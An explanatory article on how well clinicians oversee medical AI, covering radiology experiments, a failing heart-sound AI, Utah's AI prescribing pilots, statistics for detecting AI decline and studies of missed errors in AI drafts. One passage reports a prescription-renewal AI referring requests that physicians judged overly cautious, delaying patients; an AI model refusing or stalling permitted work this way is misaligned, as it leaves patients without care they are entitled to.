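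But seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Without the AI or the clinical history, their probabilities differed from the specialists' verdict (counted as 0 or 1) by an average of 0.226. Seeing the AI's predictions increased this gap by 0.003, which is within the range of chance. The clinical history reduced it by 0.009, a small but statistically significant improvement of 4%. The AI still influenced the radiologists, moving their probabilities about 18% closer to its own.

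The AI's help in some cases and harm in others cancel out in the average. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and when the radiologists were unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, in the middle of the range, and when the radiologists had been confident that the condition was absent. An overseer who used the evidence correctly would not do worse on average in any of these groups, because more information can't make a perfect reasoner's decisions worse on average.

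The claim that the AI beat most radiologists depends partly on using the five specialists' verdicts as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average verdict of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists, or 48% if the verdicts came from readings without clinical history. The finding that the AI brought no substantial average gain is more robust, since its effect ranged from an improvement of 0.006 to a worsening of 0.019 across the alternative standards.

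### Too little weight and too much overlap

To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' probabilities with and without the AI. It is Bayes' rule in terms of odds, with two weights added. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

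The weight *b* measures how strongly the radiologist responds to the AI's prediction, and *d* measures how strongly they hold to their own reading. A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that includes only what the prediction adds to their own reading. Automation bias means *b* is greater than *d*, and automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*. The best estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so a prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4.

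The radiologists also seem to have treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect. Its best-known form is correlation neglect, in which people count two overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were separate.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, so the prior probability is 10%. A radiologist sees a warning sign in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, so the sign has a likelihood ratio of 4. The sign appears in 80 patients with the disease and 180 without it, so a patient with the sign has a 31% chance (80 out of 260) of having the disease.

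An AI then flags the same patient, and its flags also have a likelihood ratio of 4. If the AI's errors are independent of the radiologist's, it flags 80% of the 80 patients with the disease and 20% of the 180 without. That leaves 64 patients with the disease and 36 without, so the probability of disease rises from 31% to 64%. If the AI is only responding to the same sign on the X-ray, it flags all 260 patients, and the probability stays at 31%. The radiologist sees the same evidence in both cases, a worrying sign and an AI flag.

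With the estimated weights, a radiologist who started at 31% would move to about 41%. That estimate is much too low if the AI's evidence is new, and too high if the AI only repeats what the radiologist already saw. The same radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight in one case and too much in another while responding to it in the same way. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would reduce the first error but make the second worse.

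Radiologists would still benefit from seeing the AI's output if automation neglect were their only error. A radiologist who correctly judges what the AI adds, but gives it too little weight, adjusts their estimate in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose they recommend follow-up whenever the probability is above 50%. If their partial adjustment moves the estimate across 50%, the full adjustment would too, so a perfect reasoner would also have changed the decision. Otherwise they keep their original decision and are no worse off than without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for every combination of evidence if the radiologist gives their own reading full weight. The estimated weight, 0.88, is close to that.

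Correlation neglect removes this protection because the step itself may be wrong. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability is above about 33%. The radiologist in the example is at 31%, so they would not recommend it. If the AI repeats the same evidence, they move to 41% and recommend follow-up that the evidence doesn't justify.

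Radiologists can even adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 60% because of a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI gives 30%. The AI's lower prediction already takes the same shadow into account, so it may be a reason to go below 60%. Taken alone, though, 30% looks like further evidence for the condition because it is above the 15% average. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas the researchers' model of a perfect reasoner lowered them.

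Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by comparing how strong the AI's prediction looked on its own with how much it added to the radiologist's reading. The last column gives the change in distance from the specialists' verdict, so a negative number is an improvement.

| The AI's prediction, taken alone | Share of readings | Effect of seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed the right way and did not overstate what it added | 25.1% | −0.095 |
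| Pointed the right way but overstated what it added | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Pointed the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The smaller losses in three quarters of the readings almost exactly offset the large gains in the other quarter.

The equation is less certain than the experiment because the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and because it assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reported without the AI capture everything their reading had in common with the AI's. Still, the version with both mistakes fitted the data much better than the two versions without correlation neglect, and only that version reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. All three versions showed automation neglect.

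Neither carelessness nor ignorance of the AI's record obviously explains these mistakes. The radiologists had read about the AI's performance and studied 50 examples of its output, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues also cite an analysis of their data in which neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained from using it. Reading X-rays well seems to be a different skill from combining one's own reading with a second one.

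The pharmacologist reviewing an AI's account of the migraine trial could make the same mistake. If both have read the same trial report, the AI's agreement adds little support for the pharmacologist's opinion, no matter how often the AI is right. It would add more if the AI had checked the patient records or analysed a different trial.

### Which cases should go to the AI?

If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to use the AI alone for the clearest cases and give the rest to a radiologist who can see its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would work best given how radiologists actually combine the evidence. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI. They valued a radiologist's time at about $10 per patient and tried a range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

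For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to about 51%, but in most of those cases the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. The AI improved radiologists' readings most clearly when it was confident that the condition was absent, but the AI alone did even better in those cases. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI's help.

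Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI", but this advice depends on the mistakes radiologists currently make. The same calculation assigned many more cases to a radiologist working with the AI when it assumed perfect reasoning. The recommendation also comes from an analysis of one condition at a time, and it assumes that radiologists wouldn't change their behaviour if they knew they were getting only the cases that were difficult for the AI. The researchers leave open whether it applies to generative AI, whose written answers don't come with a simple probability that could be used to sort them.

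A common alternative is to ask overseers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The 35 radiologists who first read every patient alone did this, and the AI's average effect on their accuracy was about the same as for the others. A radiologist who has recorded a first opinion still has to work out how much of the AI's evidence is new.

Withholding the AI's less reliable predictions looks more promising. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) measured clinicians' diagnostic accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy was 63% on their own, 53% when they saw the AI's prediction, and 62% when the system withheld uncertain predictions. However, withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more diagnoses, so it can mislead an overseer too.

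## Can experts tell from a run of cases that an AI is failing?

The weight a doctor should give a single AI output depends on how often the AI is right. Developers usually report an accuracy figure from testing, but it can go out of date when the mix of patients changes, an update introduces a fault or someone feeds the system bad inputs. A doctor who uses the AI every day seems well placed to notice a drop in accuracy.

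The doctor, though, sees only a sample. A single case reveals little about the AI's error rate, just as it reveals little about the base rate of a disease, so the doctor has to estimate the error rate from a run of cases. The psychologists in Tversky and Kahneman's survey were bad at this kind of reasoning even though they knew their results. The doctor often doesn't know which outputs were wrong and can only compare them with his or her own judgment, which is sometimes wrong too.

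### A heart-sound AI that kept getting worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when an AI starts to fail. Forty-eight participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors) classified heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help.

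The participants read that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in testing. They then judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that it was right nine times in the first block, six times in the second, five times in the third and never in the last. In the last block, the sound and the picture of the sound also came from different recordings, which was a further warning sign.

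Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the drop, because half of the participants also gave an answer before they saw the AI's, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants ended up with its wrong answer 42% of the time.

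After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported it. Professional experience and self-rated skill at listening to hearts made no difference to the accuracy results.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight, that the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the later blocks, they corrected some of the AI's errors and adopted others, doing better than the AI but worse than unassisted participants.

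The participants who answered first were following a procedure called *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think a case through before they see the AI's answer. It did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. With 24 people in each group, that gap is about 1.8 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. But the result doesn't support the idea that answering first helps, and the radiologists who read every chest X-ray alone before seeing the AI's prediction didn't benefit either.

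The experiment was artificial in several ways. The blocks always came in the same order, the decline was faster than most real ones, and the participants had no patient to examine. The mismatched pictures also make it hard to tell what caused the poor results in the last block. Schlicker and colleagues expect real failures to be more subtle and real doctors to be busier, which would make a failing AI harder to notice.

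### How visible was the decline?

Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *a*)

Here *e* is the expert's accuracy and *a* is the AI's. An expert who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time agree in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. The table gives the agreement rate for each block of the heart-sound experiment.

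| AI's accuracy | Agreement with the expert | Average agreements in ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 7.4 |
| 60% | 56% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 20% | 2.0 |

When the AI's accuracy falls by 30 points, from 90% to 60%, its agreement with the expert falls by only 18 points, because the expert also makes mistakes. Agreement would fall by the full 30 points if the expert were always right, and not at all if the expert were guessing, since a guesser agrees with any AI half the time.

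Ten cases are too few to show an 18-point fall in how often the expert agrees with the AI. Such a fall lowers the expected number of agreements in ten cases by 1.8, and chance typically moves the actual number by about 1.5 in either direction. There is about a one in four chance that the expert agrees with the AI at least as often in the ten cases after the decline as in the ten before it.

An expert who knew that 74% was the normal level would need about 40 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. An expert who had to learn the normal level from experience would need about 84 cases before the fall and 84 after it. Knowing the right answers would help a great deal. The chance of three or more mistakes in ten cases is only 7% for an AI that is right 90% of the time, but 83% for one that is right 60% of the time.

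Small declines are much harder to detect. If the AI's accuracy slips from 90% to 85%, agreement falls by three percentage points, and an expert who knew the normal level would need about 1,350 cases to detect the drop. A doctor who uses the AI ten times a day would take more than four months to see that many, and would have to keep count.

The independence assumption is probably too generous. If the same recordings are difficult for both the expert and the AI, the AI can get worse on them without agreement falling. Agreement also stays high if the expert sees the AI's answer first and moves towards it.

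So it isn't surprising that few participants noticed the AI's accuracy falling from 90% to 60%. The failure was easier to detect in the last block, where the AI was always wrong. An expert who is right 80% of the time should agree with such an AI in about two cases out of ten. If the AI were at its best, so little agreement would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand blocks.

Participants may have noticed the disagreements and blamed themselves. Those who answered first grew less confident in their first answers although their accuracy held steady, and their confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to doubt their own judgment instead of the AI's.

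At the start, deferring to the AI would have been reasonable. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 96% of the time, the AI is right in 86% of their disagreements. Once the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, the doctor is right in 73% of them. The doctor should then stop deferring, but any single disagreement looks the same as before. The main sign of trouble is that disagreements have become more common, which a doctor who treats each one as a separate case can easily miss.

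### Doctors who saw every outcome

The decline would have been much easier to detect if participants had known the right answers. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors that kind of feedback in two online experiments, with 105 doctors in the first and 118 in the second. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

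The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. Its effect is the *contingency* between treatment and recovery:

effect = P(recovery | treatment) − P(recovery | no treatment)

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the effect was 50 percentage points. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the effect was zero. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

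| | Effect of the drug | Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 50 | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment | 0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the doctors were about right for patients labelled "low sensitivity" and too optimistic for the others. In the second, they did not notice that the labels were wrong or that the drug did nothing, and they gave it average ratings of about 68 and 47.

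Vinas and colleagues call the second mistake an *illusion of causality*. It tends to occur when people often use a treatment and patients often recover anyway. In the second experiment, the doctors treated 78% of the "high sensitivity" patients, or about 23 of the 30, of whom about 16 would recover. They treated 37% of the "low sensitivity" patients, or about 11, of whom about eight would recover. A doctor who remembers patients who took the drug and got better would recall twice as many with the "high sensitivity" label, although the recovery rate was the same. To see that the drug was useless, the doctor would also have to count the untreated patients who recovered.

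The doctors' decisions also limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they treated 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients, so they saw what happened without the drug in only about three patients from each set of 30. An overseer who approves nearly everything an AI recommends has the same problem, because they rarely see what happens when a recommendation is rejected.

Sixty patients are too few to prove that a drug is useless. For a doctor who treated the average number of "high sensitivity" patients in the second experiment, chance could easily have made the drug's effect look as large as 30 points. But chance should have made the drug look harmful about as often as it made it look helpful. The scale had no negative ratings, so if doctors had calculated correctly and rated the drug 0 when it looked harmful, their average rating would have been about 8, still far below 68.

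The doctors in the first experiment gave the AI's labels an average reliability score of 3.65 out of 5, although the labels contained no information. Doctors who thought the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely, nor did those with a more positive attitude to AI in general.

Vinas and colleagues also suggest that the doctors may have been reasonable to defer to the labels. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI worked, and may have assumed that someone had already validated it. Medical training also teaches doctors to follow tested protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. But Vinas and colleagues argue that the doctors' ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries.

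Deference explains the doctors' treatment decisions better than their ratings. It may also explain part of the ratings, since a "high sensitivity" label implies that the drug works for somebody. But the instructions stated that nobody had yet proved the drug effective, and the 60 patients were the only direct evidence about it. An earlier study by the same group found the same pattern among internet users who were not doctors, so medical training doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. However, the new experiments had no comparison group of non-doctors and relied on participants to report that they were physicians. Vinas and colleagues think doctors trained in clinical research might do better, but they didn't test this.

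### What 100 acne prescriptions can show

In Utah's pilot of AI-issued acne prescriptions, supervision starts with approval of every prescription for the first 100 patients and is eventually relaxed to checks of samples. The decision to relax it depends on a run of cases. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026), which quotes the company, Nolla Health, reports that two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions and that the later sample is 10% of prescriptions each month. ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes weekly samples.

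Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases. If the AI's error rate is *p*, the chance that all 100 are correct is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. A clean record therefore makes an error rate above 3% unlikely. In general, after *n* cases with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

The calculation assumes that the physicians catch every error. If they catch only half, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*/2)¹⁰⁰ and the upper limit doubles to about 6%. Two physicians who each catch half of the errors would together catch 75% if their misses were independent, lowering the limit to about 4%. A clean record doesn't show what share of errors the reviewers catch, because careless reviewers can produce one too.

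Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, uses larger samples. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

| Cases reviewed with no error found | Upper limit if reviewers catch every error | Upper limit if they catch half |
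|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

An error rate of 3% may be acceptable if the errors are slightly unsuitable acne creams, but rare serious harm is harder to rule out. ABC News reports that Nolla's conditions for moving to the next stage include no serious adverse events, 95% agreement with physicians and written approval from the state. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, it would still have a 90% chance of seriously harming none of the first 100 patients, and a 61% chance of seriously harming none of the first 500.

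The 95% agreement target is also a noisy test with 100 cases, assuming one judgment per patient. An AI whose prescriptions physicians would accept 92% of the time in the long run has about an 18% chance of meeting the target. An AI whose prescriptions they would accept 96% of the time has about a 21% chance of missing it.

Agreement also depends on which physician reviews the case. In the first five months of the renewal pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other cases, the physician asked for more information and a second physician then reviewed the request. Agreement rose to 97% when the count included every case in which either physician found the renewal appropriate, so the choice of count would decide whether the AI met a 95% target. The reviewers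 were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

Disagreement doesn't always mean danger either. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI referred 28% of requests to a physician instead of recommending renewal, and that physicians considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. Those disagreements count against the AI's accuracy, but the main harm to patients is delay. To judge whether the AI is safe, an overseer has to count the cases where it was too cautious separately from those where it wasn't cautious enough.

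Once the acne pilot reaches its sampling stage, a decline in the AI's accuracy could go unnoticed for some time. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a month, a physician checks 20 of them, and the AI's error rate rises from 1% to 5%. If the physician catches half of the errors in that sample, they have a 60% chance of finding none in the first month. Finding a single error would not prove that the rate had risen, since even at the old rate the physician would find at least one in about 10% of months.

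The company also plans to review every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates to a physician. These reviews are a good way to find harm that patients notice, but they can't show how often the AI is wrong, because the cases are not a random sample. They would also miss an ineffective cream if the patient stopped using it.

### Who could keep count?

A hospital can combine cases from all its doctors, so it can notice a decline in an AI's performance that no single doctor could see. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than physicians to detect failures, using tools that track changes in how common a condition is and in the mix of patients. Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, though it lets the company share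 data with outside auditors whom the state has vetted.

One suitable tool is a *control chart*, which factories have long used to detect production faults. A hospital first measures how often its doctors and the AI disagree while the AI is known to be working well. It then plots the disagreement rate each week and investigates when the rate exceeds a limit, usually three standard errors above the normal level. A lower limit would produce frequent false alarms because the hospital checks the chart many times.

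The expert who is right 80% of the time normally disagrees with the AI in 26% of cases. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, disagreement rises to 44%. For one doctor with ten cases a week, the limit is about 68%, or seven disagreements, and the chance of reaching it in the first week after the decline is only 9%. For 20 such doctors with 200 cases between them, the limit is about 35%, and the chance of crossing it is about 99%. Pooling the cases makes the decline easier to detect without anyone needing more medical or statistical skill.

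Even 200 cases a week would not quickly reveal a small decline. If the AI's accuracy falls to 85%, disagreement rises only from 26% to 29%, well below the weekly limit. Detecting a decline of this size takes 1,350 cases, or just under seven weeks of data. A *cumulative sum chart* combines the evidence by adding up small deviations from week to week.

A disagreement chart works best if doctors record their own answers before they see the AI's. Otherwise they may adopt the AI's errors, which then won't show up as disagreements. Answering first didn't make Schlicker's participants more accurate, but it would give a hospital the data it needs. It also takes time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found mixed or increased workload when clinicians used AI for imaging or decision support, but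 rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. A hospital could limit the extra work by asking for independent answers in only a random sample of cases.

Regulators can track an AI across a whole programme. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes monthly reports on the prescription renewals, including cases where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed. In the first three months or so, the reported cases had risk ratings from none to "minor-to-moderate", and the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Such ratings help a regulator distinguish an unnecessary request for a blood test from a dangerous prescription. However, the reports come from the company whose product the regulator is monitoring.

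Pooling more cases does not reveal errors that doctors and the AI share. If neither can recognise an unusual heart murmur, they will agree every time. To find such errors, the hospital has to check a random sample of cases, including those in which everyone agreed, against better evidence, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart.

A rise in disagreement doesn't show what went wrong either. The AI may have got worse, the hospital may have started to see sicker patients, or new doctors may be making more mistakes. Someone who understands heart sounds has to go back to the recordings to find out which.

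## When clinicians miss AI errors, is a missing skill the cause?

Neglecting a base rate and misreading a run of ten cases are both mistakes about numbers. But doctors also overlook purely medical errors in AI-written text, and a gap in statistics can't explain those. Doctors might miss them because they trust the AI too much, have too little time or have poor incentives, and the same causes could also explain some of the mistakes that look statistical.

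### Four errors in 18 messages

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help doctors answer patient messages. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained *planted errors*, mistakes that researchers insert to measure how many a reviewer catches. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a misspelled medication name; outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination; a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot; and the dismissal of a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

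In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. At most nine sent any given faulty draft unedited, so for each error, at least four physicians edited the draft but left the error in.

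All four were domain errors, and catching them did not require the physicians to reason about probabilities, attackers or the future. Recognising ketoacidosis takes medical knowledge, and spotting a misspelled drug name takes little more than careful reading.

With only 20 physicians, 13 misses are compatible with a true miss rate of about 43% to 82%. Even 43% is more than twice the 20% assumed in the earlier example, where an AI makes 70 domain errors and 30 adjacent ones. If the overseer in that example catches only a third of the domain errors and still a fifth of the adjacent ones, the total caught is about 29. Raising the adjacent catch rate to 80% would catch 18 more errors, but raising the domain catch rate to 80% would catch about 33 more, so overseers like these physicians have more to gain inside their own field.

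### What each explanation predicts

The rival explanations differ on which errors doctors should miss and on what should help.

| Explanation | Errors that reviewers should miss most | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing adjacent skill | Errors in statistics, security or forecasting | Supplying the skill, for example by doing the calculation for them |
| Missing medical knowledge | Errors the reviewer would also make without AI | A more experienced reviewer |
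| Too much trust | Errors the reviewer would not make without AI | Hiding the AI's answer |
| Haste or workload | Errors that take longest to check | More time |
| Incentives | Errors that cost the reviewer least | Rewarding catches |

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would plant medical and statistical errors in the same documents, then randomly vary how much time reviewers have, how much they are paid for each error they catch, and whether they believe an AI or a colleague wrote the text. Weeks later, the researchers would ask each reviewer directly about the substance of every error. If a physician recognises ketoacidosis when asked but missed the error about it in the document, the physician had the knowledge and didn't use it during the review.

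Suppose 65 of 100 physicians miss a medical error in an AI draft, but only five of those 65 get the same point wrong when asked about it directly. Missing knowledge could then explain at most five of the misses. If 65 also miss a statistical error, and 50 of them answer a question about that point incorrectly, a missing skill is a much better explanation for the statistical misses. Published studies have used parts of this design but have not directly compared the two kinds of error.

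### The same readers with and without AI

The clearest evidence against a missing skill as the cause comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026) in which ten readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They could find many of these cancers on their own, so a lack of skill can't explain the drop. However, the study was small and used a set of images on which the AI made unusually many errors.

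*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested the effect of wrong written advice. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

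Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. The second group's averages include the three cases where its advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with bad advice.

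The planted mistakes were diagnostic, so they too were domain errors. Haste doesn't obviously explain the result, since the physicians had more than 12 minutes per case. But the trial had no group working without AI, so its result is harder to interpret than the breast-screening study's. A physician who didn't know the diagnosis and followed the AI would be right in one group and wrong in the other. The difference between the groups therefore reflects both misplaced trust and ordinary gaps in medical knowledge. Sánchez also points out that the trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the AI training helped.

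Physicians can also misplace their trust in human experts. In an experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), covered in the same review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, half of them with access to the AI model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If doctors generally trusted AI too much, those with access should have scored closer to the model. They may have ignored good suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't measure which. Physicians in Qazi's trial received a finished recommendation, whereas those in Goh's had to prompt the model themselves, which may partly explain why only the first group seems too trusting.

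Medical experience gives some protection, as the knowledge explanation predicts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in. With only one error and six physicians, this is very weak evidence. The heart-sound experiment, by contrast, found no benefit from experience.

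Clinicians could also lose a skill by using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that detects growths in the bowel. The endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study only compared three months before with three months after, so a change in the mix of patients might explain the fall.

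### How much work is a proper check?

Some errors are easy to recognise but slow to find. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Ashoo (2026) divides checking a medical answer into three steps: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain the claimed information, confirming that the AI interpreted them correctly, and deciding whether the conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step is quick, but the last can take about as much work as answering the question from scratch, which removes the reason for using the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

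Checking also becomes less rewarding as the AI improves. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, four of 18 drafts were faulty, so a physician who spends a minute on each draft encounters an error every four and a half minutes on average. If one draft in 100 were faulty, the same physician would encounter an error every 100 minutes. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that an organisation must therefore pay people more to stay vigilant as errors become rarer. They make an economic argument and do not measure what clinicians do.

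Ashoo describes a study, published in September 2026, in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. Detection did not improve as the clinical stakes rose, so the study found no sign that they checked most carefully where a mistake could do most harm, as they would if they divided their effort sensibly. However, the encounters were simulated, so nobody's health was at risk, and Ashoo's account doesn't separate medical errors from statistical ones.

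*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI drafts, almost always had to edit them, and saved time only inconsistently. Researchers at Dartmouth report in *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that physicians may spend longer editing a reply than writing one. A busy doctor then has to choose between checking a draft slowly and checking it quickly, but none of these studies varied the time available to see how many more errors a slower check would catch.

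Some errors would test almost nothing but a clinician's attention. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. Two of them described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who signs such a note was on the call and needs no further skill to see the mistake. If doctors let it through, the likely causes are trust, haste or indifference.

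Leaving something in an AI draft unchanged isn't always a lapse. In the emergency department study, the researchers found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Of the 36 notes that the six physicians had written by hand for the same cases, 21 left out the same item.

### Who gets the blame?

Doctors may also go along with an AI because they could be sued for disagreeing. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported that mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had overruled a correct AI. The finding comes from an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist on trial for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly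 varied what participants learned about an AI's reading of the same scan.

In the brain-bleed case, 56.3% of participants sided against the radiologist when no AI was mentioned. The share was 50.0% when the AI had also missed the bleed, which is not a significant difference, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. The lung-cancer case followed the same pattern, with 78.7% against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer and about 64% or 65% in the other two conditions, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

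Liability should therefore make doctors more willing to accept an AI's alarms, including false ones, but it explains much less about why they accept its reassurance. In the experiment, radiologists who missed the bleed along with the AI got no clear protection from its agreement, so fear of juries is a poor explanation for why a doctor would accept a draft that mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. When jurors learned how often the AI's all-clears are wrong, they were more lenient, and 34.0% sided against the radiologist.

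A follow-up with 282 mock jurors, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, tested whether reading a scan twice reduces the blame. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's flag already showing, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. A second reading takes time, so protecting radiologists against lawsuits this way can add to their workload.

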